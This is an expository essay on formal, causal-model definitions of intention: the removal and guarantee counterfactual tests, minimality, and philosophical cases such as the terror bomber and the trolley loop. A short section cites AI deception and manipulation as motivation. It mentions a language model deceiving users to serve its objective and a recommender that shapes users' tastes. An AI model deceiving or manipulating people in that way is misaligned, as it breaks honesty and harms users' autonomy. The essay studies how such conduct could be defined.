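# Counterfactual and minimality conditions in formal definitions of AI intention

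## Causal models, payoffs and the problem of side effects

A formal definition of intention is a rule for separating the effects an agent acted to bring about from those that were only side effects. Philosophers and lawyers have long drawn this distinction for people. Since about 2015, a handful of computer scientists and cognitive scientists have tried to define it mathematically for any agent, human or artificial, whose choices can be described as pursuing a payoff. Their definitions rely mainly on two conditions, both of which require a causal model and a payoff. Roughly, the counterfactual condition counts an effect as intended if the agent would have lost its reason for acting had the effect been certain to occur anyway, and the minimality condition counts only the smallest sets of effects that pass this test. Minimality prevents effects that gave the agent no reason to act from counting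 as intended just because they are grouped with effects that did.

### Bob's garage

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Three variables are enough to represent the story. D is 1 if Bob lights the fire, I is 1 if the insurer pays, and C is 1 if the car burns. Each is otherwise 0. Ward and colleagues give no payoffs, so the following numbers are only illustrative. The insurance money is worth 10 to Bob, lighting the fire reduces his payoff by 1, and whether the car burns does not affect his payoff. Doing nothing is worth 0.

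A causal model is a set of variables linked by equations that determine each one from others. Bob's model has two equations and a payoff:

- I = D
- C = D
- payoff = 10 × I − D

If he lights the fire he gets 10 − 1 = 9, and if he stays at home he gets 0, so he lights it. In each equation, the variable on the left depends on the one on the right, and no chain of dependence may run in a circle.

Fixing a variable means overriding its equation and setting its value by hand, while leaving the other equations unchanged. Suppose a clerk pays Bob by mistake while he sits at home. We model this by replacing I = D with I = 1 and keeping D at 0. The car is safe because C still depends on D, and Bob's payoff is 10. Someone who observes that the insurer has paid can infer that there was a fire and that the car is gone, but fixing I = 1 supports neither inference, because it affects only the variables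 that depend on I, not its causes. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call such an override a hard intervention.

The clerk's mistake also requires the payoff to assign a value to a combination that Bob cannot produce, I = 1 with D = 0. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds this awkward and asks whether an agent should receive the utility of an insurance payout in a world where the insured event never happened. Bob's formula returns 10 because it adds up separate values for the outcomes. The modeller chose to add them this way, and watching Bob choose between lighting the fire and staying at home could not confirm that assumption.

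### Settings, policies and the drawing

So far the model has involved no chance. Suppose now that the insurer honours the claim with probability 0.8 and, independently, the wind carries the flames to the car with probability 0.5. A setting assigns a value to every such background factor. The setting and Bob's act together determine every variable in the model.

| Setting | Probability | I if Bob lights | C if Bob lights | Payoff if Bob lights |
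|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer honours claim, wind towards car | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Insurer honours claim, wind away | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Insurer refuses, wind towards car | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Insurer refuses, wind away | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of its payoffs in each setting, weighted by the probability of that setting. For lighting the fire, it is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, which is still greater than 0.

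A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make before choosing. The agents in these models choose a policy with the highest expected utility. Bob observes nothing, so he has only two policies, lighting the fire and not lighting it. If he could find out beforehand whether the insurer would pay, he would have four. The best would be to light the fire only when the insurer will pay, which has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

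A structural causal influence model, or SCIM, is a causal model whose variables are divided into chance nodes (drawn as circles), decision nodes (squares) and utility nodes (diamonds). An arrow runs from each variable to those that depend directly on it, and an arrow into a decision node means that the agent sees the variable at the arrow's start before deciding. Utility nodes take numerical values, and the agent maximises their expected sum. Bob's model has a decision node D, chance nodes I and C, and two utility nodes, one for the money (10 × I) and one for the cost of the fire (−D). Arrows run from D to I, from I to the money node, from D to the fire-cost node, and from D to C. No arrow leaves C.

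Hammond and colleagues call the same construction with more than one agent a structural causal game. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses an older framework that has no utility nodes. Instead, a single function assigns a utility to each complete world. The agent may also be unsure which causal model is true, so probabilities range over models as well as settings of the background factors, which are called "contexts". The absence of utility nodes is not a purely notational difference, because a utility node is a variable and can therefore be fixed.

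### Two effects, one reason

In the version without chance, the equations for I and C have the same form, I = D and C = D. Bob foresaw both effects with certainty, and he caused both, in the sense that neither would have happened if he had stayed at home. But he lit the fire for the money, and the car played no part in his reasons. So neither the causal link from act to effect nor Bob's confidence in that link distinguishes the two effects.

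Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness does not separate the payout from the burnt car either. It starts from how much more likely the act made an outcome than an alternative would have, and shrinks if the alternative would have been a greater burden on the agent. Bob's fire raised the probability of both outcomes from 0 to 1, and staying at home would have been no burden to him, so he scores 1 for each. An agent can also intend an outcome and score 0 for it. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones means to kill Smith and poisons him, unaware that a third man, Black, stands ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if he does not. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0.

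The causal diagram looks more promising, since an arrow leads from I to the payoff and none leads from C. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, every intended outcome lies on a path from the decision to a utility node, but lying on such a path is not enough to make an outcome intended. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models a runaway trolley heading for five people, which an agent diverts onto a side track where it kills one. The model counts the rescue as 5 and the death as −1. The death lowers the agent's payoff, and the agent threw the switch in spite of it. A definition has to capture whether an effect helped to make the act worth choosing, which requires comparing what the agent would have gained under other assumptions.

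### Direct intent and foreseen side effects

Lawyers distinguish direct intent from oblique (or indirect) intent. A person directly intends a result that is the purpose of the act or a necessary means to that purpose. Oblique intent covers side effects that the person knew to be virtually certain. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) reviews the English and American law, including cases that clarify what direct intent requires. The result need not be likely, since an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still directly intends the death if he hits. The person also need not welcome the result for its own sake. In a 1960 English case, the defendant had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he intended to corrupt a public official, since the bribe was his means.

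The standard illustration of oblique intent, from the Law Commission of England and Wales, resembles Bob's fire. Someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, not wishing to kill the passengers but knowing that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. English courts can treat this as murder. Under the direction in *R v Woollin*, jurors may infer intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant appreciated this. The American Model Penal Code distinguishes acting purposely from acting knowingly.

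Ashton also represents the bomb case as a causal model. The owner receives a payoff of 100 for the insurance, 1 for the shopping trip he would otherwise take, and a negative payoff for the deaths. By Ashton's analysis, the owner does not directly intend the deaths under either the 2015 or the 2018 definition. Ashton accepts this result and adds a separate clause for oblique intent, which covers side effects whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either outright or given that the intended result occurs. The conditional probability matters when the bomb is unreliable, because a 1.5 per cent chance of detonation makes the deaths unlikely overall but still certain if the owner gets his money.

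This clause does not use the agent's payoff. Under it, Bob obliquely intended the loss of the car when the car was certain to burn, but, with a threshold of 0.9, not when the wind gave it an even chance of burning. An agent can therefore obliquely intend a side effect, even though the effect was not among the agent's reasons for acting. The definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues aim to capture direct intent, which covers only effects that were among those reasons.

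Both pairs of terms depend on what the agent believed. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when, in his agitation, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's causal model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. When judging intention, one therefore normally reads the SCIM as a model of the agent's beliefs rather than of the world.

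### Why the distinction matters for artificial agents

Several complaints about AI systems presuppose intention. Lying, as traditionally defined, includes an intention to deceive. A language model that produces a falsehood because its training data contained it differs from one that does so because the user's believing it serves the model's objective. Without an agreed test for intention, researchers have tended to avoid the problem. Ward and colleagues cite work on lie detection by Pacchiardi and others, who left intent out of their definition of lying for language models on the ground that nobody had clearly defined intention for such systems. They also cite Carroll and others, who describe a manipulative system as acting "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and they object that this phrase is not precise. A recommendation algorithm may well alter its users' tastes, but whether that is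 manipulation depends a good deal on whether the altered tastes were a means to longer viewing or a by-product of it.

Definitions of intention have practical consequences for responsibility. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note that when an act has both good and bad effects, moral judgments of it can change dramatically depending on which effects the agent intended. Ashton is concerned with software that learns, without instruction from anyone, to do what would be a crime if a person did it. Its owner can plead ignorance, and there may be nobody whom a court can hold responsible. A usable definition of intent would weaken that plea and give developers something to check before release. A court with access to an algorithm can also inspect its estimates of what would follow from an act, which Ashton sees as an advantage over human defendants, but he concedes that some learning methods never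 explicitly predict the results of an action. He also expects algorithms to cause criminal harm more often as a side effect than as an aim. If he is right, even a perfect definition of direct intent would not cover the more common kind of case, which would need another rule.

### The line of descent

Earlier logics of intention in computer science, such as that of Cohen and Levesque (1990), represented goals and plans but not utilities or counterfactuals. In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added both by using influence diagrams, which have state, decision and utility nodes much like those of a SCIM. They looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal would change the agent's best policy, and used this to predict how people judge trolley cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner adapted the idea to causal models in 2018. They fixed variables at their values under the agent's actual act instead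 of removing nodes, and let the modeller choose which alternatives to compare with that act. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues restated this definition for structural causal games, treating the model as a shared description of the situation rather than as one agent's beliefs. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, also appeared in 2023 and covered how to define and mitigate deception by AI systems. Ward and colleagues' 2024 paper then addressed intention itself, in SCIMs with a single decision. It tied intention to outcomes in particular settings, so Bob can intend the payout in a setting where his fire causes it, but not in one where the insurer would have paid him anyway.

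## The counterfactual test: guaranteeing an effect or removing it

Suppose that Bob's fire had no influence on whether the insurer paid. This could happen in two ways. If the insurer refuses to pay whatever Bob does, he gets −1 for lighting the fire and 0 for staying at home. If the insurer pays whatever Bob does, he gets 9 for lighting the fire and 10 for staying at home. Bob stays at home in both cases, so the difference between them is easy to overlook.

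Under the removal test, an effect counts as intended if the agent would have given up the action had it not produced that effect. Under the guarantee test, an effect counts as intended if some alternative would have been at least as good for the agent had the effect also occurred under that alternative. The loss of Alice's car doesn't count as intended under either test. Bob would get 9 from a fire that spared the car, so he would still light it. If he stayed at home and the car burned for some other reason, he would get 0, which is less than 9.

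### Part (a) of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say informally that an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action not affected it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. They give two reasons the bomb might make no difference to Rufus. He may be about to die of a heart attack, which guarantees his death, or he may be wearing a bomb-proof vest, which removes it. In the ordinary trolley case, they use only removal. They say the agent did not intend the death on the side track because he would have pulled the lever even if the man had survived.

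Their formal condition, part (a) of Definition 4.4, is a guarantee test. It applies to a set of variables O′, which may have one member or several. In slightly simplified notation, the set passes if

Σₛ Pr(s) × U(a, s) ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of Σₛ Pr(s) × U(a′ with O′ fixed at o′(a, s), s)

Here s is a causal model together with a setting, and Pr and U are the agent's probabilities and utilities, so the left-hand side is the expected utility of a, the action the agent performed. On the right, the agent does a′ instead, but the variables in O′ keep the values o′(a, s) that they would have had under a. REF(a) contains the alternatives that the modeller compares with a, and the maximum is over these alternatives. Because the maximum is outside the sum, the agent has to choose the same alternative for all s.

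The values o′(a, s) can differ from one s to another, so "guarantee" has a slightly unusual meaning here. The test guarantees the effect only for those s in which the action would have produced it. If the insurer honours the claim with probability 0.8, Bob stays at home and receives the payout only in the cases where lighting the fire would have earned it. Staying at home is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 7 for lighting the fire, so the payout passes the test.

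A tie between the two options is enough to pass the test. If lighting the fire had no downside for Bob, he would get 10 from lighting it and 10 from staying at home with the payout guaranteed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a strict inequality when they first explain the idea, and under that version an arsonist who faced no downside would have intended nothing.

Part (b) of the definition requires O′ to be minimal, and the agent intends to affect every variable in such a set. An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up taking. In one example, a surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, knowing that the operation may be fatal, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he did not intend the death. A later definition therefore adds that an agent intends to bring about only the best of the values he thought possible.

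### Why the tests agree about Bob

Let b be the value of an effect to the agent, r the value of everything else the action brings, including its costs, and q the value of an alternative that does not produce the effect. The removal test compares r with q, since the action has lost its effect and the alternative never had it. The guarantee test compares b + r with b + q. The b cancels, so both tests count the effect as intended when q is at least r, provided the removal test also treats a tie as giving up the action. The value of r is −1 for the payout and 9 for the car, and q is 0 for both.

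The cancellation requires additive payoffs, meaning that the effect is worth b whether it comes with the action or with the alternative. If the effect's value depends on what else happens, the tests can disagree.

### Two effects of one action

A driver is stuck in snow outside two houses. If he shouts for help, his neighbours Nora and Felix will both come out. Shouting has a utility of -1 for him, getting the car free has a utility of 10, and staying silent has a utility of 0.

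If either neighbour can push the car out alone, the removal test gives an odd result. Had either Nora or Felix stayed indoors, the other would have freed the car, so shouting would still have been worth 9. By this test, the driver intended to bring out neither of them, although he had no other reason to shout. By the guarantee test, he intended both effects, because silence would have been worth 10 if either neighbour had been coming out anyway. Even if he wanted somebody to come and did not mind who, that is closer to intending both effects than to intending neither.

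Now suppose that the car is heavy and both neighbours are needed to move it. If Nora doesn't come out, shouting gets the driver −1, so her coming out counts as intended under the removal test. The same is true of Felix. If only Nora is guaranteed to come out, the driver gets 0 by staying silent, because she can't move the car alone. That is less than the 9 he gets by shouting, and the result is the same if only Felix is guaranteed. This time neither effect counts as intended under the guarantee test, as long as it is applied to one effect at a time.

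Both tests can also fail when applied to a single effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give Louis a second set of preferences, on which each death is worth 50 to him. He then plants the bomb to kill Sibella, whether the vest protects Rufus or Rufus is going to die anyway. The last row of the table has the same structure with smaller numbers, and the figures for Felix and Nora are the same.

| How the driver's payoff depends on the neighbours | Shout | Shout, Nora stays in | Silence, Nora comes anyway | Silence, both come anyway |
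|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if either comes | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 if both come | 9 | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 for each who comes | 9 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Fixing sets of effects together solves this problem, which is why part (a) refers to O′ rather than to a single variable. If both neighbours are guaranteed to come out, silence is worth 10 in every row. Sets would also help the removal test. If neither neighbour comes out, shouting brings −1 in every row, and the driver would not have shouted. The driver example therefore gives no reason to prefer one test to the other once each may consider several effects together.

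### Kamm's party

Sets do not remove the disagreement in a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, which Liao (2008) reports in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. We want to give a party for fun. The party will leave a big mess, and we would not give it if we had to clean up alone. But we foresee that our friends will feel indebted and help, so we go ahead.

Suppose the fun is worth 10, the mess −12, and the friends' cleaning 12 if there is a mess and 0 otherwise. The party is then worth 10 − 12 + 12 = 10, and not having it is worth 0. Without the cleaning, the party would be worth 10 − 12 = −2 and we would call it off, so the removal test counts the cleaning as intended. For the guarantee test, suppose our friends come to clean even though there was no party. There is nothing to clean, so we get 0, which is less than 10. Adding the mess to the set still gives −12 + 12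 = 0. Fun without a party is worth 10, the same as the party. Under this test, we therefore intended the fun, and no set needs to include the cleaning.

Kamm reaches the same verdict. She argues that we give the party *because* our friends will clean up, but not *in order to* make them clean up, and only the latter would make the cleaning intended. The fun is our primary reason. The mess could defeat that reason, and the cleaning prevents this, so the cleaning gives us a secondary reason but not a goal. She concludes that refusing to act without an effect does not show that one intended the effect. This objection applies to the removal test but not to the guarantee test, because the cleaning is useful only for dealing with the mess that the party creates, and the alternative involves no such mess.

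The guarantee test still classifies indebtedness as a means when it is one. In one of Liao's variants, the host is standing for the board of a country club and gives the party so that his friends will feel indebted and vote for him. If the votes are worth 5 to him and the party costs 1, he gets 4 by giving the party but would get 5 if his friends felt indebted without it.

Liao doubts that Kamm's distinction matters much morally. Suppose we invite a very wealthy friend to an expensive restaurant, expecting him to insist on paying, and we would not go if we expected to pay. If the evening is worth 10 to us and the bill is 12, the arithmetic is the same as for the party. Liao accepts that we do not arrange the dinner to get him to pay, but thinks we are still taking advantage of his wealth. If he is right, people can exploit others through effects that the guarantee test classes as unintended.

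### The man on the loop

Kamm wanted to use the distinction in a harder case, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's variant of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back towards the five people. Diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits a man on the loop and stops. Many people think diverting it is permissible, although hitting the man seems to be a means of saving the five. Kamm replies that we divert the trolley because it will hit him, not in order to hit him. Diverting it removes the threat to the five from the front but creates a new one from behind. The collision deals with this new threat much as the friends deal with the mess.

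Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the agent intended to hit the man but not to kill him. In their model, the trolley stops whenever it hits him. With the rescue again worth 5 and the death −1, diverting the trolley is worth 4. If we leave the lever alone but guarantee the collision, the trolley still stops and the outcome is again worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the collision passes the test.

This result reverses under a different equation, in which the five survive only if the trolley leaves the main track *and* the man stops it. If we now fix the collision but leave the lever alone, the man dies and the trolley hits the five from the front, an outcome worth −1. So the collision fails the guarantee test and only the rescue counts as intended, which agrees with Kamm's view. Under the removal test, the collision counts as intended with either equation, because diverting a trolley that then misses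 the man gains nothing. The guarantee test can therefore fail to classify a means as intended when that means works only in combination with the action.

This is hard to accept if Liao's main objection to Kamm is sound. He finds it implausible that the agent's end is to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*. Being hit from behind would be just as lethal, so the end must be to prevent the trolley from hitting them at all, and the collision serves that end directly. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, similarly argues that the friends' indebtedness does not cause the fun, whereas hitting the man is causally necessary for saving the five. He adds that Kamm no longer accepts the Doctrine of Triple Effect, the principle she built on the distinction. One can still keep her verdict on the party. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defines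 an intended effect as one that the agent either has as an end or believes to be part of the causal sequence leading to that end. On this definition, the hosts do not intend the cleaning, but the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision.

Kamm also proposed replacing the counterfactual test with conditions adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who intends an effect looks for means to it, tries another way if the first fails, and drops conflicting intentions. Liao gives a counterexample to the first two conditions. A guest's mortal enemy, unaware that he himself is deathly allergic to nuts, asks the guest to pass them. The guest does so and clearly intends the death, though he hasn't looked for other means of killing his enemy and wouldn't try one. The removal test also has trouble with this case if the guest would have passed the nuts anyway out of good manners.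 If the death is worth 10 to him and good manners 1, passing the nuts is worth 11. Guaranteeing the death alone makes refusing worth only 10, but guaranteeing both makes it worth 11, the same as passing. The guarantee test therefore counts the death as intended when it is applied to sets of effects.

### Bennett's bomber

Philosophers often discuss such tests through the example of a terror bomber, who kills civilians to demoralise the enemy, and a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and foresees civilian deaths. Bennett's lectures *Morality and Consequences* (1980) are a standard reference. Markoč distinguishes three versions of the counterfactual test in this literature. They concern whether, if the effect had not occurred, the agent's plan would have failed, he would have tried to produce the effect in some other way, or he would have been disappointed. Markoč finds the last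 version in Bennett's work.

Critics object that these questions do not pick out harm intended as a means, and Markoč counts Bennett himself, in later work, among these critics. Suppose that by a miracle the enemy loses heart although no civilian has died. The terror bomber has what he wanted, so he has no reason to bomb again and may well be glad that nobody was hurt. The test would imply that he never intended the deaths. Redescribing the bomber as wanting the civilians only to *seem* dead has the same consequence, and *Plans and their Accomplishment* traces this redescription to Bennett.

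In a causal model, the critics' miracle makes two changes. It sets the deaths to zero and keeps the enemy demoralised. Suppose that bombing lowers the bomber's utility by 1, that it demoralises the enemy by killing civilians, and that demoralising the enemy raises his utility by 10. With both changes, bombing gives him 9. If we only set the deaths to zero and let the consequences follow, the enemy is not demoralised and he gets −1. The ordinary removal test makes only this first change, so it counts the deaths as intended. The guarantee test also counts them as intended, because if the deaths had another cause, he would get 10 without bombing. This answers the miracle objection but not the redescription objection, which disputes whether the deaths belong in the causal chain at all.

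Markoč instead thinks that "terror bomber" is underspecified, because the bomber may intend to kill the civilians, to use them without harming them, or to bomb them without caring what happens to them. Their survival would frustrate only the first intention. He admits this reply assumes that intending something involves being attracted to it for its own sake, which is a demanding requirement for a mere means.

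He also regards the test as only a necessary condition for intention, because the party example shows that passing it is not sufficient. The example of the driver with the light car casts doubt on necessity too, at least when the test removes single effects. If the driver intended to bring Nora out, he intended it even though her staying in would have left him no worse off.

### "Intentionally" in ordinary judgment

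Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, propose another counterfactual, which varies the agent's attitude instead of the effect. They argue that people judge that someone did X intentionally to the extent that the person's attitude towards X caused X in the usual way, through a decision. In the party example, this test agrees with the removal test. If the hosts had not cared whether anyone cleaned up the mess, they would have left the 12 out of their calculation and cancelled the party, and nobody would have cleaned up.

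In their first study, 195 participants read 19 short statements about a woman called Anne, such as that she was sweating or that she stole a pound of peaches. Half rated how intentional each event was, and the other half rated how much it depended on her wanting it to happen. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.96 across the statements. This is strong evidence that the two judgments are closely related in everyday cases, though such cases are unlikely to distinguish one counterfactual from another.

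One later study adapted Chisholm's case of Louis and his uncle. A woman is driving to buy a gun when the man she means to kill steps in front of her car. Participants rated the killing 6.78 out of 7 for intentionality if she recognised him and accelerated, but 2.76 if she did not recognise him and braked too late. Ratings of whether her desire caused his death also fell, from 6.17 to 3.48. Another study described people who succeeded against their own expectations, such as a bowler told that the pins weighed 200 pounds. Participants rated these agents only 2.24 out of 7 for believing that they would succeed but 4.64 for intentionality, so intentionality does not seem to require a confident belief in success. A further study described a brain implant that turns on the air conditioning when it detects that an employee would like the room cooler. As Quillien and German had predicted, judgments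 of causation and intentionality diverged when the employee's wish took effect without a decision.

Ordinary judgments differ most clearly from the formal tests in a case devised by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. A company chairman starts a profitable programme, saying that he does not care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, participants rated the harm 7.26 out of 9 for intentionality, but when it helped, they rated the help only 3.06. Causation ratings differed less, at 7.23 for the harm and 4.42 for the help. Quillien and German's explanation is that people imagine a chairman who cares about the environment as he should, and who would have stopped the harmful programme but not the helpful one. Under the removal and guarantee tests, neither effect is intended, because the chairman's payoff does not depend on either. Markoč suspects that participants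 switch between two senses of "intentional", acting knowingly and aiming at the result. If so, the ratings are weak evidence against a definition of direct intent.

Quillien and German's committee study resembles the driver's two cases, but with two people acting instead of one. Mr A, who nearly always votes Yes, and Mr B, who nearly always votes No, both vote to give a professor new computers. When the rule required both votes, participants rated Mr B as giving her the computers more intentionally than Mr A did (5.67 to 5.22 out of 7). When one vote was enough, they rated Mr A higher (5.39 to 4.83). The differences are modest, and the reported numbers of participants are inconsistent, since excluding 61 of 199 recruits leaves 138, not 133. Still, when one vote was enough, participants rated both men above the midpoint of the scale, even though the professor would have received her computers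 if either man alone had voted No.

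## The minimality clause and the effects it strikes out

Testing effects in sets works sensibly for the stranded driver, but it also allows a passing set to include every side effect. Bob gets 9 from lighting the fire. He would get 10 by staying at home if the payout were guaranteed, whether or not the loss of Alice's car was guaranteed too. The set {payout, car} therefore passes the guarantee test, and so does a larger set that adds the smoke and the noise of the fire engines. If every member of a passing set counted as intended, Bob would have intended every effect of the fire.

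### Part (b) and the superset clause

Part (b) of Definition 4.4 removes the extra members. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that O′ pass part (a) and that every strict subset of O′ fail it. In the notation used for part (a), each strict subset O* must satisfy

Σₛ Pr(s) × U(a, s) > max over a′ in REF(a) of Σₛ Pr(s) × U(a′ with O* fixed at o*(a, s), s)

A set is sufficient if it satisfies part (a), and minimal if it also satisfies part (b). Bob's set {payout, car} is sufficient but not minimal, because {payout} is sufficient by itself. The only strict subset of {payout} is the empty set, which guarantees nothing. Staying at home is then worth 0, less than 9, so the empty set is not sufficient and {payout} is minimal.

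Under the definition, the agent intends to affect O if O is all or part of a minimal sufficient set. So the agent intends a single effect if it belongs to at least one such set. The driver with the heavy car shows why O can be only part of the set. His only minimal sufficient set is {Nora, Felix}. If O had to be the whole set, he would intend to bring out the pair without intending to bring out Nora. If the car is light, {Nora} and {Felix} are each minimal sufficient sets, but the pair is not. He then intends to bring Nora out and intends to bring Felix out, but does not intend to bring out both. That seems a fair description of someone who needs one helper and doesn't mind which.

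Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wrote the two clauses with Louis's bomb in mind. Louis loses 200 if he goes to jail, but they do not say how likely he thinks this is. Suppose he puts it at 10 per cent, and that jail depends on his planting the bomb and not on who dies. The risk of jail then reduces the expected value of planting the bomb by 20. In the first version of the story, Rufus's death is worth 100 to him and Sibella's is worth nothing, so planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. Doing nothing is worth 100 if Rufus is going to die anyway, and 0 if only Sibella is. So {Rufus} is the only minimal sufficient set, and part (b) excludes Sibella.

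In the second version, each death is worth 50 to Louis, and planting the bomb is still worth 80. One guaranteed death is now worth less to him than planting the bomb, but two are worth more, at 100. The minimal sufficient set therefore contains both deaths, and the superset clause implies that he intends each one. This reasoning holds only if the expected loss from jail is below 50, which means a chance of jail below 25 per cent. At 25 per cent or above, a single guaranteed death is at least as good for Louis as planting the bomb, so each death forms a minimal set of its own and he still intends both.

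The paper's two versions treat ties differently. The full version has "at most" in part (a) and "greater than" in part (b), as above, while the version in the AAAI conference proceedings has "less than" and "at least". Under the proceedings version, an arsonist who faces no downside again intends nothing. Suppose instead that the fire has a downside of 10 for Bob, so that lighting it and staying at home are both worth 0. Under the full version, the empty set is then sufficient and no other set can be minimal, so if Bob lights the fire, he intends none of its effects. The full version seems preferable, since actions with no downside are common and exact indifference is rare.

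### The cigarette and the sneeze

Part (b) resembles a condition that Halpern and others had already used to define causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) sets three conditions that must hold for certain values of some variables to be an actual cause of an event. AC1 requires that the variables had those values and that the event occurred. AC2 requires that the event would not have occurred if those variables had taken some other values, possibly with further variables held at their actual values. AC3 requires that no smaller part of the proposed cause meets AC1 and AC2.

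Without AC3, irrelevant events could count as part of a cause. If someone drops a lit cigarette and sneezes, and the cigarette starts a fire, the fire would not have happened had they done neither, so the two together would qualify as a cause. AC3 rules this out because dropping the cigarette qualifies by itself. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* makes the same point with a match, and credits Heckerman and Shachter, and the philosopher David Lewis, with recognizing the need for such a condition.

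The burnt car is as irrelevant to Bob's reasons as the sneeze is to the fire. It makes no difference to his payoff, and few people would object to leaving it out. But part (b) can also remove effects that the agent wanted and that do affect its payoff.

### Benefits, costs and slack

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not give a general rule for which effects survive, but one follows easily in a simple case. Suppose that there is one alternative, which is worth 0 and produces none of the effects. Suppose also that payoffs add up, and that fixing one effect does not change another. The action is worth all its benefits, minus all its harms to the agent, minus its cost. The alternative with a set of effects fixed is worth the benefits in that set minus the harms in it. The set is sufficient when

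all benefits − all harms − cost ≤ benefits in the set − harms in the set

Subtracting the right-hand side from both sides leaves only what is outside the set:

benefits left out ≤ cost + harms left out

If the effects are uncertain, the same inequality holds for expected values, because in each setting, part (a) gives each effect the value it would have had under the action.

An effect that does not matter to the agent changes neither side of this inequality. Removing it from a sufficient set leaves a smaller sufficient set, so it can never belong to a minimal one. Removing a disliked effect increases the right-hand side, so disliked effects never belong to a minimal set either, as long as the effects do not interact. Minimal sets therefore contain only benefits. The slack is the amount of benefit that a sufficient set can leave out, and it equals the cost plus all the harms to the agent.

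Whether an agent intends a welcome effect depends on the slack. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice and enjoys the loss of her car. The payout is still worth 10 to him, and lighting the fire still costs 1.

| Effects besides the payout | Slack | Fire | Home, payout guaranteed | Home, payout and car guaranteed | Car intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, worth 0.5 to Bob | 1 | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 | No |
| Car, worth 2 to Bob | 1 | 11 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
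| Car, worth 2; damage of 3 to Bob's own house | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | No |

In the first row, Bob would have no further reason to light the fire once the payout was certain. In the second, he would still light it to burn the car, because he would gain more from that than he would lose from the fire. In the third, the fire also damages his house, so he would lose 4 and gain only 2 by burning the car. Bob dislikes Alice equally in the last two rows, but the damage to his own property changes whether he intended to burn her car.

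More generally, a benefit belongs to a minimal set exactly when some group of the other benefits, possibly empty, can be left out without exceeding the slack, but leaving out this benefit too would exceed it. A benefit larger than the slack always meets this condition, and a smaller one may meet it in combination with others. If the fire costs Bob 1 and the loss of the car is worth 0.5 to him, he does not intend to burn the car. Now suppose the fire also destroys Alice's fence, and that loss is worth 0.7 to him. Together the two losses are worth 1.2, so a guaranteed payout is no longer enough. Guaranteeing either loss along with the payout is enough, because the loss left out is worth less than 1. The minimal sets are therefore {payout, car} and {payout, fence}, and Bob intends both losses, although he would have intended neither if it had been the only one.

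If an action has no cost and no harms to the agent, the slack is 0, and the full version of the definition counts every welcome effect, however slight, as intended.

### When Louis prefers one death to the other

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider only equal values for the two deaths Louis wants. Suppose instead that Rufus's death is worth 60 to him and Sibella's is worth 40. If both deaths are guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 100 to Louis whatever the chance of jail, but planting the bomb is worth less as that chance rises.

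| Chance of jail | Expected cost of jail | Planting the bomb | Nothing, Rufus dies anyway | Nothing, Sibella dies anyway | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 | {Rufus, Sibella} |
| 25% | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 | {Rufus} |
| 35% | 70 | 30 | 60 | 40 | {Rufus}, {Sibella} |

Louis intends Sibella's death when the chance of jail is 10 per cent, does not intend it at 25 per cent, and intends it again at 35 per cent. His intention changes at 20 and 30 per cent, where the expected loss from jail reaches 40 and 60.

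This pattern makes sense if intending an effect means having it as a reason that could have decided the matter. At 10 per cent, Sibella's death would have been reason enough to plant the bomb, because it is worth 40 to Louis and jail counts only 20 against it. At 35 per cent, Rufus's death would not have been enough, and Louis acts only because Sibella will die too. At 25 per cent, Louis would have planted the bomb for Rufus's death alone but not for Sibella's alone, so her death is neither enough to justify the bomb nor needed to justify it. On this account, he welcomes her death in that case but does not intend it.

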